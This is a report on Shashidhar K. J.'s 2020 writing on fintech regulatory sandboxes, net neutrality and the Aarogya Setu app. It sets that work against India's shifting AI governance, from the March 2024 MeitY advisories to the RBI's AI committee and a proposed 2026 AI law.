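# Shashidhar K. J. on Technology Regulation and AI Governance in India

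## Who Shashidhar K. J. is and what is on record of his views on AI

Shashidhar K. J. is a technology policy researcher and a former Visiting Fellow of the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a public policy think tank in India. ORF lists his broad themes as technology and financial technology (fintech), which is the use of software to deliver payments, loans, insurance and other financial services. Within these themes, he has worked on telecommunications and media, digital payment systems, and net neutrality, the rule that network operators must treat all internet traffic alike. He was an Associate Fellow at ORF in October 2019, and in May 2020 ORF published his issue brief on how Indian financial regulators try out new products. His name appears there as "Shashidhar K J", "Shashidhar K.J." and "Shashidhar KJ".

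Much of this work concerns products that reached the Indian public before it was clear how the law applied to them. India's government has faced a similar difficulty with artificial intelligence since 2023. It began with notices to technology companies, went on to voluntary guidelines, and has since moved towards a possible AI law in 2026. Shashidhar has no known article, talk or interview on AI, and no known comment on the March 2024 government notice that set off much of the public argument, though a newspaper column or panel remark may still turn up.

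The Observer Research Foundation (ORF) lists 23 texts under the tag "AI regulation" from August 2023 to April 2025, some of them translations, and none is by Shashidhar K. J. One of them, *Moving Horizons* (Saran, Nandi and Patil, 2024), argues for a framework under which regulators would keep identifying and managing the risks of AI as those risks change. ORF states under its articles that the views belong to the authors, so this proposal cannot be taken as evidence of his views.

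Shashidhar (2020) mentions AI in passing in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, a brief that examines a scheme in which the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, lets firms test financial products on real customers for a limited time with some rules relaxed. He noted that the technologies the RBI would accept for testing included AI and machine learning, as well as mobile applications, data analytics and blockchain. A data protection bill of the time would have let a new Data Protection Authority set up its own test schemes for AI, with broad exemptions for the firms taking part. They would not have had to state a clear and specific purpose for using personal data, or to limit how much they collected and how long they kept it. Shashidhar wrote that it was unclear whether firms in the RBI's scheme would get the same exemptions.

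That uncertainty would have mattered from the start of the test to a lender training a credit model on customers' payment records. But his observation is about a possible overlap between two legal schemes, and it implies no view on whether AI needs its own law. The question also no longer applies, because the government withdrew the bill in 2022 and Parliament passed a different statute, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, in 2023.

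The brief is still the best evidence of how he thinks about regulating new technology, because in it he weighs a regulatory method against its drawbacks and makes recommendations. Two shorter articles from the same spring, neither of which mentions AI, show what he asks for when an industry or a government wants an exception to ordinary protections. He also continued to write about payments. The Observer Research Foundation lists an April 2021 commentary by him in Marathi, whose title translates roughly as "Towards safe digital transactions".

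### Two articles on emergency measures

He wrote the earlier article, the Observer Research Foundation's *Net neutrality in the time of COVID-19*, with Shruti Jain in April 2020. Indian rules forbid zero-rating, in which a telecom operator lets customers visit chosen websites without using up their data allowance. The concern is that making some sites free steers people away from the rest. That month the operators' trade body, the Cellular Operators Association of India, asked the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) to allow zero-rating for sites with information on COVID-19. Its list contained the health ministry's site, the World Health Organization's site and a few privately run dashboards.

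TRAI's rules allow exceptions in a "grave public emergency", and Shashidhar and Jain granted that the request looked reasonable at first glance. But they pointed out that very little public data showed how well the networks were coping or whether Indians were struggling to reach information about the virus. They also thought the choice of sites was open to bias and wanted a transparent process for choosing them, since people rely on many sources besides official ones. Nobody could say when the emergency would end, and the association had said that its list might "evolve", so a narrow exception could widen and remain in place.

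Shashidhar and Jain asked TRAI to demand an extraordinarily high standard of justification and to set clear timelines for withdrawing any permission it gave. They also suggested a remedy that needed no exception. If poorer subscribers could not afford to go online, operators could give them extra data to use anywhere on the internet. The large operators had already extended the validity of prepaid packs and added talk time, so extra data would have built on relief they were already giving. Shashidhar and Jain don't estimate what the data would cost or how fast it would reach people. A defender of zero-rating would object to that omission, since a short list of free health sites is cheap and quick to arrange. They would presumably answer by pointing to the politics of the moment. Operators were arguing that the industry should lead the enforcement of net neutrality, and a precedent won in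 an emergency could have helped the operators later.

In June 2020 Shashidhar, now writing alone, published *Aarogya Setu App and its many conflicts* with the Observer Research Foundation. The paper discusses the contact-tracing app that the National Informatics Centre, a government agency, had released on 2 April. On installation, the app collected a user's name, gender, age, profession, travel history and telephone number, and linked them to a device ID in a central database. Two phones that came near each other exchanged IDs over Bluetooth. The app also recorded GPS location, which the system built by Google and Apple did not. These records stayed on the phone until the user registered symptoms, when the app sent them to the central server so that officials could trace contacts and map clusters.

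He did not oppose the app. He called health surveillance one of the key tools against the disease and accepted that individual rights have to give way somewhat to the common good in a public health emergency. He also welcomed the decisions to publish the source code and lift the restrictions on reverse engineering. His complaint was partly about reach. The developers wanted at least half the population to install the app, but by his figures some 550 million people in India used feature phones, which could not download it. Meanwhile, the app was becoming a condition of work and movement. On 1 May the home ministry made it compulsory for public and private employees, though it later softened the order. The city of Noida threatened residents who lacked the app with up to six months in jail, and food delivery companies would not let their workers begin a session without it.

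He also complained about how the arrangement would end. Under the privacy policy, users could cancel their registration and have their information deleted 30 days later, but the app gave them no way to cancel. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) had issued a data-sharing protocol that would expire after six months, but it could be extended, and the expiry did not apply to the app itself. The developers already planned to add telemedicine, online pharmacies and home diagnostics, and officials described the app as groundwork for a national system of health records and insurance claims. Shashidhar called this function creep, the spread of a system beyond the purpose for which people first accepted it. He thought it unwise to expand the app far beyond contact tracing while India had no personal data protection law, and wanted the government first to include people without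 smartphones and show that the app worked.

The government can now cite the 2023 Act, whereas in 2020 it had no such statute. He is not known to have said whether the Act gives the protection he had in mind.

In both articles he accepts that an emergency may justify unusual measures, and then asks what will stop them from outlasting it. His reasoning may not carry over to AI, because a contact-tracing app that the state pushes onto phones differs from a general-purpose model that a private company sells. He also wrote both pieces more than two years before ChatGPT brought such models to a mass public.

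### The terms of India's AI debate

MeitY, whose data-sharing protocol he discussed in 2020, is also the lead ministry on AI. It administers the Information Technology Act of 2000, the main statute on online services. Mohanty and Sahu (2024), in a study of the Indian debate for the think tank Carnegie India, treat it as the nodal ministry for technology, the Indian term for the one that coordinates policy across government. But the RBI still supervises lenders and TRAI regulates telecom operators, whatever software they run.

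Much of MeitY's power over technology companies comes from the legal category of the intermediary, a service that receives, stores or transmits electronic content on behalf of others. The category includes social networks, and the Act also names telecom operators, search engines, online marketplaces and online payment sites, so it covers much of the field Shashidhar has studied. The law's "safe harbour" shields intermediaries from liability for what their users post, provided they take the precautions that the government's rules require and remove unlawful material when a court or the government orders it. Roy Chowdhury and Singh, in *Nurturing digital adoption with light touch regulation*, count the survival of this protection among the things that make India an easier place to do business. AI fits the category awkwardly because a chatbot composes its own words instead of carrying a user's,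 so it is debatable whether the company behind it is hosting someone else's content.

An advisory is a notice in which a ministry tells firms how it expects them to comply with existing law. Parliament does not vote on it, and it lacks the standing of formal rules made under an Act, so lawyers dispute whether it is binding. Firms still seldom ignore one, because a platform that did might later have to persuade a court that it had taken proper precautions and deserved its safe harbour. In March 2024 MeitY used an advisory to demand that firms get permission before releasing certain AI models, then dropped the demand in a second advisory after criticism. *India's foray into regulating AI*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says the change eased concerns about over-regulation.

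The argument over that episode reflects a choice between styles of regulation. Light-touch regulation, such as India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025, relies on existing law and voluntary measures and adds few binding duties. According to the law firm Khaitan & Co's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), the drafting committee concluded that existing laws could deal with a substantial portion of the risks. The government's reasons, according to Law School Policy Review (2026), are that AI is changing quickly and is hard to define, so an early statute could be "half-baked" and discourage experiment. The same article recommends enforceable safeguards. Enforcement is the weak point of the light-touch approach, because a company that breaks a voluntary commitment faces no penalty unless it also breaks an existing law.

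Under sectoral regulation, the authority that already oversees a field also regulates the AI used in it. If a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan, the RBI would set the rules for that model, as it does for the bank's other lending practices. The regulator knows the business and already has powers of inspection. This approach is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot that people consult about both their debts and their medicines, because no single regulator is responsible for it.

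Risk-based regulation imposes stricter duties on systems that could cause more harm. The European Union's AI Act is the standard example. According to Entrepreneur India's *India's AI Guidelines Adopt A Softer Approach But With Scope And Limitations*, the Act has categories from minimal to unacceptable risk, and developers of "high risk" systems must test them before sale, document them and provide for human oversight, with heavy fines for breaches. The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review (July 2026) reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". Risk-based regulation spares harmless software most of the burden, but officials must sort uses by danger in advance, and a general-purpose model may have uses that nobody listed.

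A government can combine all three. It could leave most AI to existing law and let the RBI write rules for lending, with much stricter requirements for a model that refuses loans than for one that tells customers when a branch opens. Parliament could also pass a dedicated AI law and still leave banks to the RBI. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026) reported mid-year that the government seemed to be departing from its earlier position that it was not considering such a law. The test scheme that Shashidhar studied in 2020 was also a mixture. The central bank, acting only for its own sector, relaxed capital and management requirements for a few firms but held them to the rules on customer privacy and money laundering.

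## His 2020 case for testing new products under a regulator's eye

Shashidhar assessed the RBI's test scheme, known as a regulatory sandbox, in ORF Issue Brief No. 361, published in May 2020 (ORF's web page now dates it May 2023). He supports the scheme and calls it an "exciting opportunity" for Indian fintech firms, but he does not accept it as a substitute for consultation. He also wants regulators to give firms a permanent place to bring their questions.

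The word "sandbox" comes from software, where engineers test new code in isolation from critical systems. A regulatory sandbox, though, involves live products and real money, so a failure can hurt someone. Shashidhar traces the idea to Project Catalyst, which the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau created in 2012, and the present model to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which set out its scheme in 2015. India had no sandbox in the late 2000s, when companies developed mobile wallets before clear rules covered them, and the RBI responded with guidelines that capped how much money a wallet could hold. A sandbox would let the regulator watch a product like that on a small scale before writing the rules.

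### How the RBI's scheme worked

The Reserve Bank of India's *Draft Enabling Framework for Regulatory Sandbox* (2019) would have admitted only start-ups with a net worth of at least 50 lakh (5 million) rupees. The final *Enabling Framework for Regulatory Sandbox* (2019), released four months later, cut the threshold to 25 lakh and opened the scheme to banks, financial institutions and other companies. Shashidhar welcomed the change because large companies also launch new products. Applicants had to show that their product filled a gap in the market, that an existing rule hindered it, or that it needed a rule that did not yet exist.

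The RBI's list of eligible products included retail payments, money transfers, marketplace lending, digital identity checks and financial advice. Its list of technologies included AI and machine learning. The RBI excluded credit registries, cryptocurrency services and anything that regulators or the government had banned.

Firms went through the process in themed groups called cohorts. RBI staff had four weeks to screen applications, four to design the tests with the applicants, and three to vet the designs and propose changes to the rules. Customers could then use the products for up to twelve weeks, and staff had four more to evaluate the results. The stages add up to as many as 27 weeks, roughly the six months a cohort was ordinarily supposed to take.

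During the test, the RBI could relax its requirements on liquidity, board composition, management experience, financial soundness and track record, deciding case by case. It would not relax those on customer privacy, secure storage of payment data, transaction security, or checks against money laundering and terrorist financing. This division makes sense for a small trial because a thinly capitalised firm with a few hundred customers can do only limited damage if it fails, but it can still leak its customers' data or let criminals move money.

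The framework also provided for limits on the number of customers, the size of transactions and the losses customers could suffer. Firms had to explain the risks, obtain explicit consent, let people withdraw, and carry liability insurance until three months after leaving the scheme. Firms, not the RBI, bore any liability. When the test ended, the relaxations lapsed and firms had to comply fully with the ordinary rules. Shashidhar agreed with the time limit, arguing that an indefinite suspension of rules would unbalance the wider market.

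Shashidhar reports that a fintech firm had to partner with a bank or another entity under the RBI's jurisdiction, citing RBI officials who spoke to him anonymously in October 2019. The published framework has no such general condition, though several products that later passed the test had named partner banks.

### The evidence he gave for sandboxes

Shashidhar cited results from Britain, where about 75% of the firms in the FCA's first cohort completed testing. Of those, 90% went on to a wider launch, so roughly two-thirds of the cohort reached the market. More than 40% received investment during or after their tests. He took these figures from a 2018 guide to financial innovation by Kieran Garvey, Ben Shenglin and colleagues, which the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance published with several partners.

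The figures show that firms can go on to launch after testing in a sandbox, but not that the sandbox caused the launches. The FCA selected its participants, accepting 29 of 99 applicants for the fifth cohort, for example, and promising firms might have launched and raised money without it. A launch also doesn't show that customers were better off. Shashidhar cites the view that it was too early to draw firm conclusions about the FCA scheme's effect on competition.

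Shashidhar compared sandboxes with other tools using a 2019 survey by the World Bank and CGAP, a partnership that promotes financial services for poor people. The survey covered 31 regulatory agencies in 28 countries. Sandboxes had accepted 200 of 522 applicants, or 38%. Innovation hubs, through which regulators advise firms without necessarily running live tests, had accepted 1,390 of 1,889, or 74%. He called the hubs "far more effective".

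That conclusion goes beyond the survey's evidence. A hub may offer a meeting and some advice, while a sandbox can let a firm serve the public under weaker rules, which a careful regulator should often refuse. The two may also attract different applicants. Neither rate shows whether the products worked, customers lost money, or the regulator wrote better rules afterwards. The survey does show that hubs reached more firms, taking in about seven times as many as the sandboxes.

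His statement that firms benefited more from guidance than from waivers has a similar problem. The survey's respondents were regulators, and the chart Shashidhar reproduces is a count of the services they offered to firms. It shows that guidance was the most common service, not that it was the most useful.

### His reservations

Cost is one of his main concerns. Surveyed regulators had spent between US$25,000 and more than US$1 million on a sandbox and needed one to 25 full-time staff. The RBI planned to use three. In Britain each firm had its own case officer. One insurance company, Canlon, credited this arrangement with saving time and said the sandbox process took about a month, compared with seven to twelve months for an ordinary application. RBI officials told Shashidhar that individual case officers would be costly and challenging to provide, so India was taking on the expense of live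 trials without them.

He also worried about customers. Firms in Singapore's sandbox were exempt from the usual rules for resolving disputes with consumers, but had to disclose that they were in a test and explain the main risks. The RBI's consent and insurance requirements address some of this concern. They do less to address another danger he raised, that customers will mistake a firm's place in the sandbox for the regulator's endorsement. A notice that the central bank is supervising a trial could strengthen that impression.

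Established firms can also complain that a lender outside the sandbox must meet its capital requirements at all times, while a competitor inside may not have to. The caps on customers and the short test keep this advantage small. It could grow if investors treat admission as a mark of quality. AssetVault, a firm in the FCA's second cohort, said they did. The RBI's final rules partly address the complaint by letting banks enter the scheme themselves.

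Shashidhar's remaining reservation was that a regulator could end up pursuing a goal outside its legal mandate. Regulators often set up sandboxes to increase competition, but the RBI's main functions are to issue banknotes, maintain reserves and secure monetary stability. The RBI partly avoided this problem by defining the scheme's purpose as responsible innovation, efficiency and benefit to consumers, without mentioning competition. The concern would matter more if a successful test threatened the income of the banks that the RBI also supervises.

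Despite these doubts, he argued that India should ideally widen the sandbox to let firms test cryptocurrencies under supervision, and feared the country would fall behind technologically if it stayed hostile to them. Officials disagreed on whether a cryptocurrency was a currency, which the RBI would regulate, or a security, which would fall under the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI). A trial could have produced evidence on how people used the products, but it could not have contained the price swings that worried regulators, because those arise in markets outside the test. The RBI has not taken up the suggestion, and cryptocurrency was still on its list of exclusions in 2024.

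### Why he wanted an innovation office as well

An innovation office is a regulator's standing contact point, where firms can ask how the rules apply to a new product. Drawing again on the Cambridge guide, Shashidhar argued that regulators can answer most of the questions a sandbox raises more cheaply and without a live test. For example, a company that wants to know which identity checks apply to its wallet needs an answer from an official and gains little from a three-month trial. The office would also keep the regulator informed about what firms were building.

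The RBI had listed less reliance on industry consultation alone as a benefit of its sandbox. Shashidhar instead wanted trials to add evidence to a conversation that continued before and after them, and he asked regulators to set up a feedback loop with participating firms. He does not discuss the risk that officials who meet companies every week may come to share their outlook, or that firms with good lawyers will use the office most. The case for the office is still stronger than the acceptance rates he used to support it, because it rests on the kind of help that small firms need.

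His interest in advice also came from the industry. On 9 October 2019, ORF hosted a discussion in Mumbai under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not identify the speaker. The participants included people from PayPal India, the lender Slice, a payments bank, Deloitte and the Maharashtra government. The published list of participants includes no RBI official or consumer group. Speakers close to the banks found the RBI approachable, while others thought it did not listen enough to young firms that challenged the banks.

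The brief's five formal recommendations came out of that meeting, so they are not Shashidhar's alone. They are that regulators should connect their separate sandboxes, hire more people, open a formal office for innovators, join international networks, and keep up with data protection law. He also argues for the office in his own voice, before describing the meeting and again in his conclusion.

Shashidhar was also concerned about coordination between regulators. The RBI, SEBI and the insurance regulator each had or planned their own sandbox, with different terms. An insurance test, for instance, ended once the product had 10,000 customers or had collected 50 lakh rupees in premiums, while the RBI's tests ended on a set date. A firm that sold loans bundled with insurance could face two sets of officials. The FCA accepted products from several parts of finance into a single scheme, but Shashidhar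 suggested that the RBI learn instead from the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which acted as the main contact for products that crossed into securities or insurance. The meeting recommended harmonised jurisdiction and better communication between the schemes, but did not propose merging them.

### Rules or principles

Participants in Mumbai complained that Indian financial regulation was becoming more rule-based, meaning that the regulator prescribes the steps a firm must take. In principles-based regulation, the regulator sets an outcome and lets the firm decide how to reach it. For example, a rule might require a lender to check two named documents before opening an account, while a principle would require it to be confident of the customer's identity.

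Shashidhar sets out the drawbacks of both rules-based and principles-based regulation and does not choose between them. Detailed rules make it clear what the law allows, but firms can follow them exactly and still miss their purpose. Principles leave more room for new methods, but firms may apply them inconsistently and cannot be sure what the regulator will accept. Firms also need skilled staff to design their own controls, which favours large companies, so flexible regulation may not always help start-ups.

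The participants went further and agreed that regulation should follow the business model, an understandable view from people who run the businesses. But the cap on wallet balances, which Shashidhar credits with curbing wider financial risks, worked by forcing companies to fit their model to a rule.

One participant described a deal with a foreign client that collapsed partly because the client needed to process payment data on European servers, while the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) required companies to store it in India. A sandbox would probably not have saved the deal. The RBI's *Enabling Framework for Regulatory Sandbox* (2024) requires firms to store data locally even during a test.

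### What the RBI's sandbox has produced

Shashidhar wrote before any cohort had finished and expected the results to show more about the scheme's merits. The table gives figures up to 31 March 2026 from the Reserve Bank of India's *Regulation, Supervision and Financial Stability* (2026). "On tap" refers to firms that applied outside the fixed windows, on the themes of closed cohorts.

| Theme | Applications | Shortlisted for testing | Successful exits |
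|---|---|---|---|
| Retail payments | 32 | 6 | 6 |
| Cross-border payments | 27 | 8 | 4 |
| Small-business lending | 22 | 8 | 5 |
| Preventing financial fraud | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Any theme | 22 | 5 | 1 |
| On tap | 22 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 134 | 37 | 21 |

The RBI shortlisted about 28% of applicants, and 19 of the 33 firms in the five completed cohorts exited successfully. These rates are lower than the British ones, but they measure different things. A successful exit means that the RBI found the product viable within the limits of the test. Banks and other regulated firms may then consider adopting it. The RBI's figures do not include how many products reached the market, so none is comparable to the FCA's 90%.

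Some of the products match needs Shashidhar described. He had noted that India still had hundreds of millions of feature phones and large areas with poor connections. The Reserve Bank of India's *Regulatory Sandbox (RS)* lists PaySe, an offline digital cash product for rural areas, in the retail payments cohort. Another successful product, Trusting Social, raises the privacy question he had raised about live testing. It passed in the fraud cohort and uses mobile subscriber data to estimate whether a loan applicant will default. That could help people with no credit history, but it also lets a phone record affect someone's access to a loan.

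The tests have been slow. According to the Reserve Bank of India's *Regulatory Sandbox (RS)* (2022), the RBI named the cross-border payment firms in September 2021 and announced the results ten months later. Only four of the eight had completed the test, and all four passed. Going by the RBI's published dates, the same interval was almost seventeen months for small-business lending (*Regulatory Sandbox*, 2023) and slightly over seventeen for the fraud cohort (*Regulatory Sandbox*, 2024). The 2019 framework had allowed sixteen weeks for testing and evaluation together. The exit notices do not list the relaxations each firm received, so it is hard to judge whether the delays also prolonged an advantage over competitors.

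In December 2020 the RBI lowered the scheme's net worth requirement to 10 lakh rupees and admitted partnership firms. In February 2024 it lengthened the usual cohort to nine months, including up to five months of live testing, and required firms to comply with the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023. Shashidhar had questioned whether sandbox firms might escape the limits on collecting and keeping personal data, and this requirement settles that doubt for the RBI's scheme. In April 2025, according to its *Regulatory Sandbox* notice, the RBI began accepting applications on any theme throughout the year, with AI among the suggested topics.

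The RBI has also created something close to the office he wanted. Its FinTech Department holds Finquiry sessions in Mumbai, where firms can seek clarification, and Finteract sessions, which take officials to other cities. In the year to March 2026, ten Finquiry sessions drew about 1,100 participants and four Finteract sessions drew about 450, while the sandbox had shortlisted 37 firms since 2019. Attendance does not show how many people got a useful answer, and there is no evidence that the RBI acted on his brief. Still, these figures support his expectation that advice can reach far more firms than live trials can.

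### The RBI's committee on AI in finance

In December 2024 the RBI set up a committee on the responsible use of AI in the financial sector, chaired by Pushpak Bhattacharyya of the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, as Law.asia's *RBI issues FREE-AI framework as roadmap for finance sector* reported. The committee's report of August 2025 made 26 recommendations, half on enabling innovation and half on reducing risk. One was an AI innovation sandbox, a secure, controlled environment where firms could build and test AI products.

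This sandbox would differ from the one Shashidhar studied. The RBI's existing scheme accepts only products that are technically ready for wide release, and the RBI does not supply firms with data or a technical testbed. The committee wanted firms to be able to build products in the new sandbox as well as test them, and it separately recommended shared infrastructure to widen access to data and computing power. Its proposal is therefore closer to a software engineer's sandbox, where products are tested before the public uses them. A small company could check whether its lending model worked on realistic records before using it for real loans.

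Live trials would still be useful, since past records cannot show how customers will respond to a new service. But the short tests that suit payments are a poor fit for AI in lending. Testers can see within a few weeks whether a payment goes through, but many of a credit model's mistakes appear only when borrowers stop repaying, often long after a five-month test has ended. The lending cohort's five successful exits are therefore weak evidence of how those products will perform over the life of a loan.

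The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) was still assessing the committee's report in May 2026. For 2026-27, it planned to start work on the AI sandbox and establish a "principle-based framework" for AI in finance. A framework based on principles addresses the complaint ORF's guests made in 2019, though the RBI's rulebook remains large. In November 2025, the RBI consolidated more than 11,000 instructions into 244 sets of directions without reviewing their substance.

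Some of the committee's proposals are fairly specific. It wanted regulated firms to adopt a board-approved AI policy and to tell customers when they are dealing with an AI system. It also favoured lighter compliance for low-risk uses. A bank would know that it needed the policy and the notice, but it might have to work out for itself how to show that its model was sound. Shashidhar's warning about the skills needed to apply principles is relevant here, because a small lender that buys its model from a supplier may have no staff who can check it.

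## India's AI policy from the 2024 advisory to the proposed law of 2026

The RBI can write AI rules for lenders because it already licenses and inspects them. MeitY has no comparable authority over the companies that build AI models, so it began with the intermediaries that its existing rules cover. On 26 December 2023 it sent them an advisory about deepfakes, which are realistic but fabricated images, recordings or videos. Intermediaries had to tell users clearly which content the IT Rules prohibit, according to the press release in Vikaspedia's *MeitY issues advisory to all intermediaries to comply with existing IT rules*. The ministry was restating existing duties, since the rules already prohibited misinformation and impersonation.

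### The two advisories of March 2024

The next advisory, dated 1 March 2024, went much further. MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024) required companies to get the "explicit permission of the Government of India" before offering Indian internet users any AI model that was "under-testing" or unreliable. They also had to label such a model's output as possibly wrong, and MeitY suggested a pop-up asking users to acknowledge this. Companies had to ensure that their systems did not permit bias or threaten the integrity of elections. Anything that could serve as a deepfake needed a label or permanent metadata that investigators could use to identify the software, its user or the first creator. MeitY told companies to comply immediately and report within 15 days, and it warned of prosecution under the IT Act and criminal law.

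*MeitY’s advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024), by the law firm JSA, links the advisory to a row over Google's chatbot Gemini. India was also preparing for a general election, which helps explain the clause on electoral integrity.

Ministers began to narrow the demand within days. On 4 March Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior IT minister, posted on X that only large platforms, not start-ups, needed permission, as ThePrint's *Govt clarifies on advisory asking companies to seek nod for AI platforms* reported. He described permission, labelling and consent as an "insurance policy" for platforms that consumers might otherwise sue. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, said the same day that the advisory was for "significant social media intermediaries", a legal category for social networks with at least five million registered users in India.

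The two statements differ on who needs permission. A large company that sells AI models but runs no social network would need it on Chandrasekhar's account but not on Vaishnaw's. The law firm AZB & Partners adds, in *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024), that some start-ups have very large user bases, and that the Act and the rules define neither "start-up" nor "large platform".

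On 15 March MeitY replaced the advisory. The new version dropped the permission requirement and the 15-day report, but kept the labels, the consent notice, the metadata and the clause on bias. It also required companies to make sure that people did not use AI on their services to break any law in force, whereas the first version had mentioned only the IT Act and its rules. Neither minister's exemption appeared in the new text, which still addressed all intermediaries and platforms. According to Business Today (2024), however, MeitY sent it to eight services: Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Google and YouTube, Twitter, Snap, Microsoft and LinkedIn, and ShareChat.

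Commentators disagreed even about the main change. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary website, says those eight companies still needed approval. AZB & Partners read the replacement as ending the requirement for everyone, which is more convincing because the firm goes through the new text clause by clause.

### The dispute over legal force

The first advisory demanded immediate action and mentioned prosecution, yet both ministers said that compliance was voluntary. JSA doubted that MeitY had the power to issue it. The IT Rules let the ministry give guidance to publishers, but JSA found it unclear whether this extends to notices about AI governance. It also noted that Indian courts have often held advisories to be non-binding. AZB & Partners reached the same view of the replacement advisory, because MeitY had not issued it under any applicable provision of the Act.

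Arya Tripathy (2024) offers companies more practical guidance in *Analysis*, arguing that much of the replacement advisory simply explains how the binding Rule 3 of the IT Rules applies to AI. An intermediary that ignored the explanation could therefore breach the rule and lose its safe harbour.

On this reasoning, each clause of the advisory has only as much force as the existing law behind it. A social network whose AI tool helps users spread prohibited misinformation is at legal risk with or without an advisory. But neither the Act nor the rules required a licence for AI, so no law supported the permission clause. A company that launched without permission would not clearly have broken any law, though few companies would want to test this against a ministry that had just threatened prosecution.

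### Four reactions

Start-ups warned that the permission requirement could put a young company out of business before its product worked, and that it favoured big firms with the staff to handle compliance. MeitY had set no deadline for its decisions, so a founder with six months of cash could not know whether approval would come in time. Chandrasekhar's exemption only partly addressed start-ups' fears because he announced it in a post on X, which had no statutory effect.

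Lawyers also objected that the permission clause set up a licensing scheme that the IT Act did not authorise, which Tripathy called arguably an overreach. She also thought the clause unworkable. India had no testing standard, certification or recognised laboratory by which a company could show that a model was reliable, and even the most widely used models make errors and keep changing. MeitY had not explained what applicants should submit. Tripathy contrasted this with the US executive order of October 2023, which required developers to disclose the results of safety tests but not to obtain a licence. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.) The RBI's sandbox was also clearer for applicants, because the central bank published its entry criteria and a timetable before it took applications.

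In April 2024, the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras published a more sympathetic critical essay. The essay called the first advisory timely, given the coming election, but blamed the reversal on a lack of consultation. It argued that companies could hardly comply with the ban on bias without technical guidance, evaluation data or safety benchmarks. Because engineers cannot always trace who made a deepfake, it recommended measures that slow its spread. It also proposed that India classify AI systems by function and risk of harm, with several agencies coordinating oversight, instead of issuing one-off notices. Until then, it suggested, platforms could report their own test results for independent experts to evaluate.

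The Singapore-based researcher Karthik Nachiappan (2024) gives the most favourable reading in *India’s Nimble AI Approach*, seeing the withdrawal as a sign of agility. In his view, the government wants the economic benefits of AI and will deal with problems as they arise. He thinks it put responsibility back on companies while making clear that it could still act against those whose tools fuel misinformation.

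The ministry corrected its mistake quickly, in two weeks, but the correction was incomplete. "Platform" and "unreliable" remained undefined, and companies still had to act immediately. Nachiappan himself considers the lack of information about the advisory's scope and effects its critical problem, and a short consultation would probably have exposed that before publication. The episode is better evidence that the government listens to industry than that it has a good method for making AI policy.

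### From guidelines to a promised law

MeitY was already considering a new statute, the Digital India Act, which would cover AI. In March 2024 AZB & Partners expected a draft to go out for consultation that July. Two years later the Information Technology Act of 2000 was still the main law, and Vaishnaw continued to say that it predated modern AI.

The government chose voluntary measures first. It released the India AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025, with seven principles and recommendations in six areas, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). The guidelines proposed an AI Safety Institute, an expert committee on technology and policy, and a body called the AI Governance Group. They also recommended reviewing existing law for gaps in areas such as liability, copyright, data protection and the misuse of generative AI, as IANS's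 *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reported. On 19 December 2025 the government told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, that India could rely on existing laws and sectoral regulators and did not need a single AI law at that stage.

Deepfakes were an exception to the voluntary approach. In February 2026 MeitY amended the IT Rules, which, unlike an advisory, bind intermediaries. Platforms such as X and Instagram must now remove AI-generated content within three hours if a court or competent authority flags it. According to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026), the definition of such content covers authentic-looking audio and visual material created or altered by AI. It excludes routine editing, accessibility improvements and good-faith educational or design work. The government has since proposed labels that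 stay visible throughout a video. The three-hour limit helps victims of fake videos, which can reach millions of people in a day, but it leaves platforms almost no time to question an order against satire or a genuine recording.

By the summer of 2026 officials were talking about a broader law. अंशु (2026) reported in Business Standard's Hindi edition in June that the government was planning a risk framework and a statute, and might introduce a bill that year. One purpose was to give the central government legal power to hold someone accountable when an AI tool breaks the rules. On 3 July IT Secretary S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, said that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". He thought existing law had coped with the first problems, such as deepfakes. *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (Kumar, 2026) places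 his remarks in the context of growing worries about disinformation and cyber threats. Krishnan would not predict a date, since his ministry can draft a bill but does not control when it comes out.

On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). It would cover safety, deepfakes, cybersecurity, psychological harm and skills. He wanted a "techno-legal" solution, meaning technical safeguards alongside legal rules, and said industry had to take primary responsibility for the risks. On 23 October he said the risks had crossed a threshold that called for a law, Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026) reported. By then the paper was due in the "coming weeks". EconoTimes noted that he did not say why the government had changed its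 mind.

The consultation paper had not appeared by 6 December 2026. MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). India therefore has a list of topics for its AI law but no published proposal on who would enforce it, which systems it would cover or what penalties it would impose.

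### The case for and against each approach

The March 2024 advisory is a good argument for light-touch regulation. MeitY tried to control a technology before it could define what it was controlling, and the damage was small because it could withdraw the notice in two weeks. Parliament would have needed far longer to fix the same mistake in a statute. The ministry delayed the consultation paper because models are changing faster than officials can write about them, which also supports a light touch. If Krishnan is right that existing law handled the early problems, the approach has already had some success.

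But the government still intervened in companies' affairs in 2024 while relying on existing law. That reliance led MeitY to act through a notice of doubtful validity, which ministers then revised on social media. Companies can plan around a strict rule more easily than around an informal one that may change within days. Voluntary commitments also do little for people harmed by AI systems. The officials who defended this approach in December 2025 were saying by July 2026 that it might no longer be enough.

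The case for sectoral regulation is strongest in finance. The RBI has several years of experience with live trials, whereas few people at MeitY could judge whether a credit model was sound. Vaishnaw named banking, finance and insurance among the industries adopting AI quickly, so existing regulators would cover much of the serious use.

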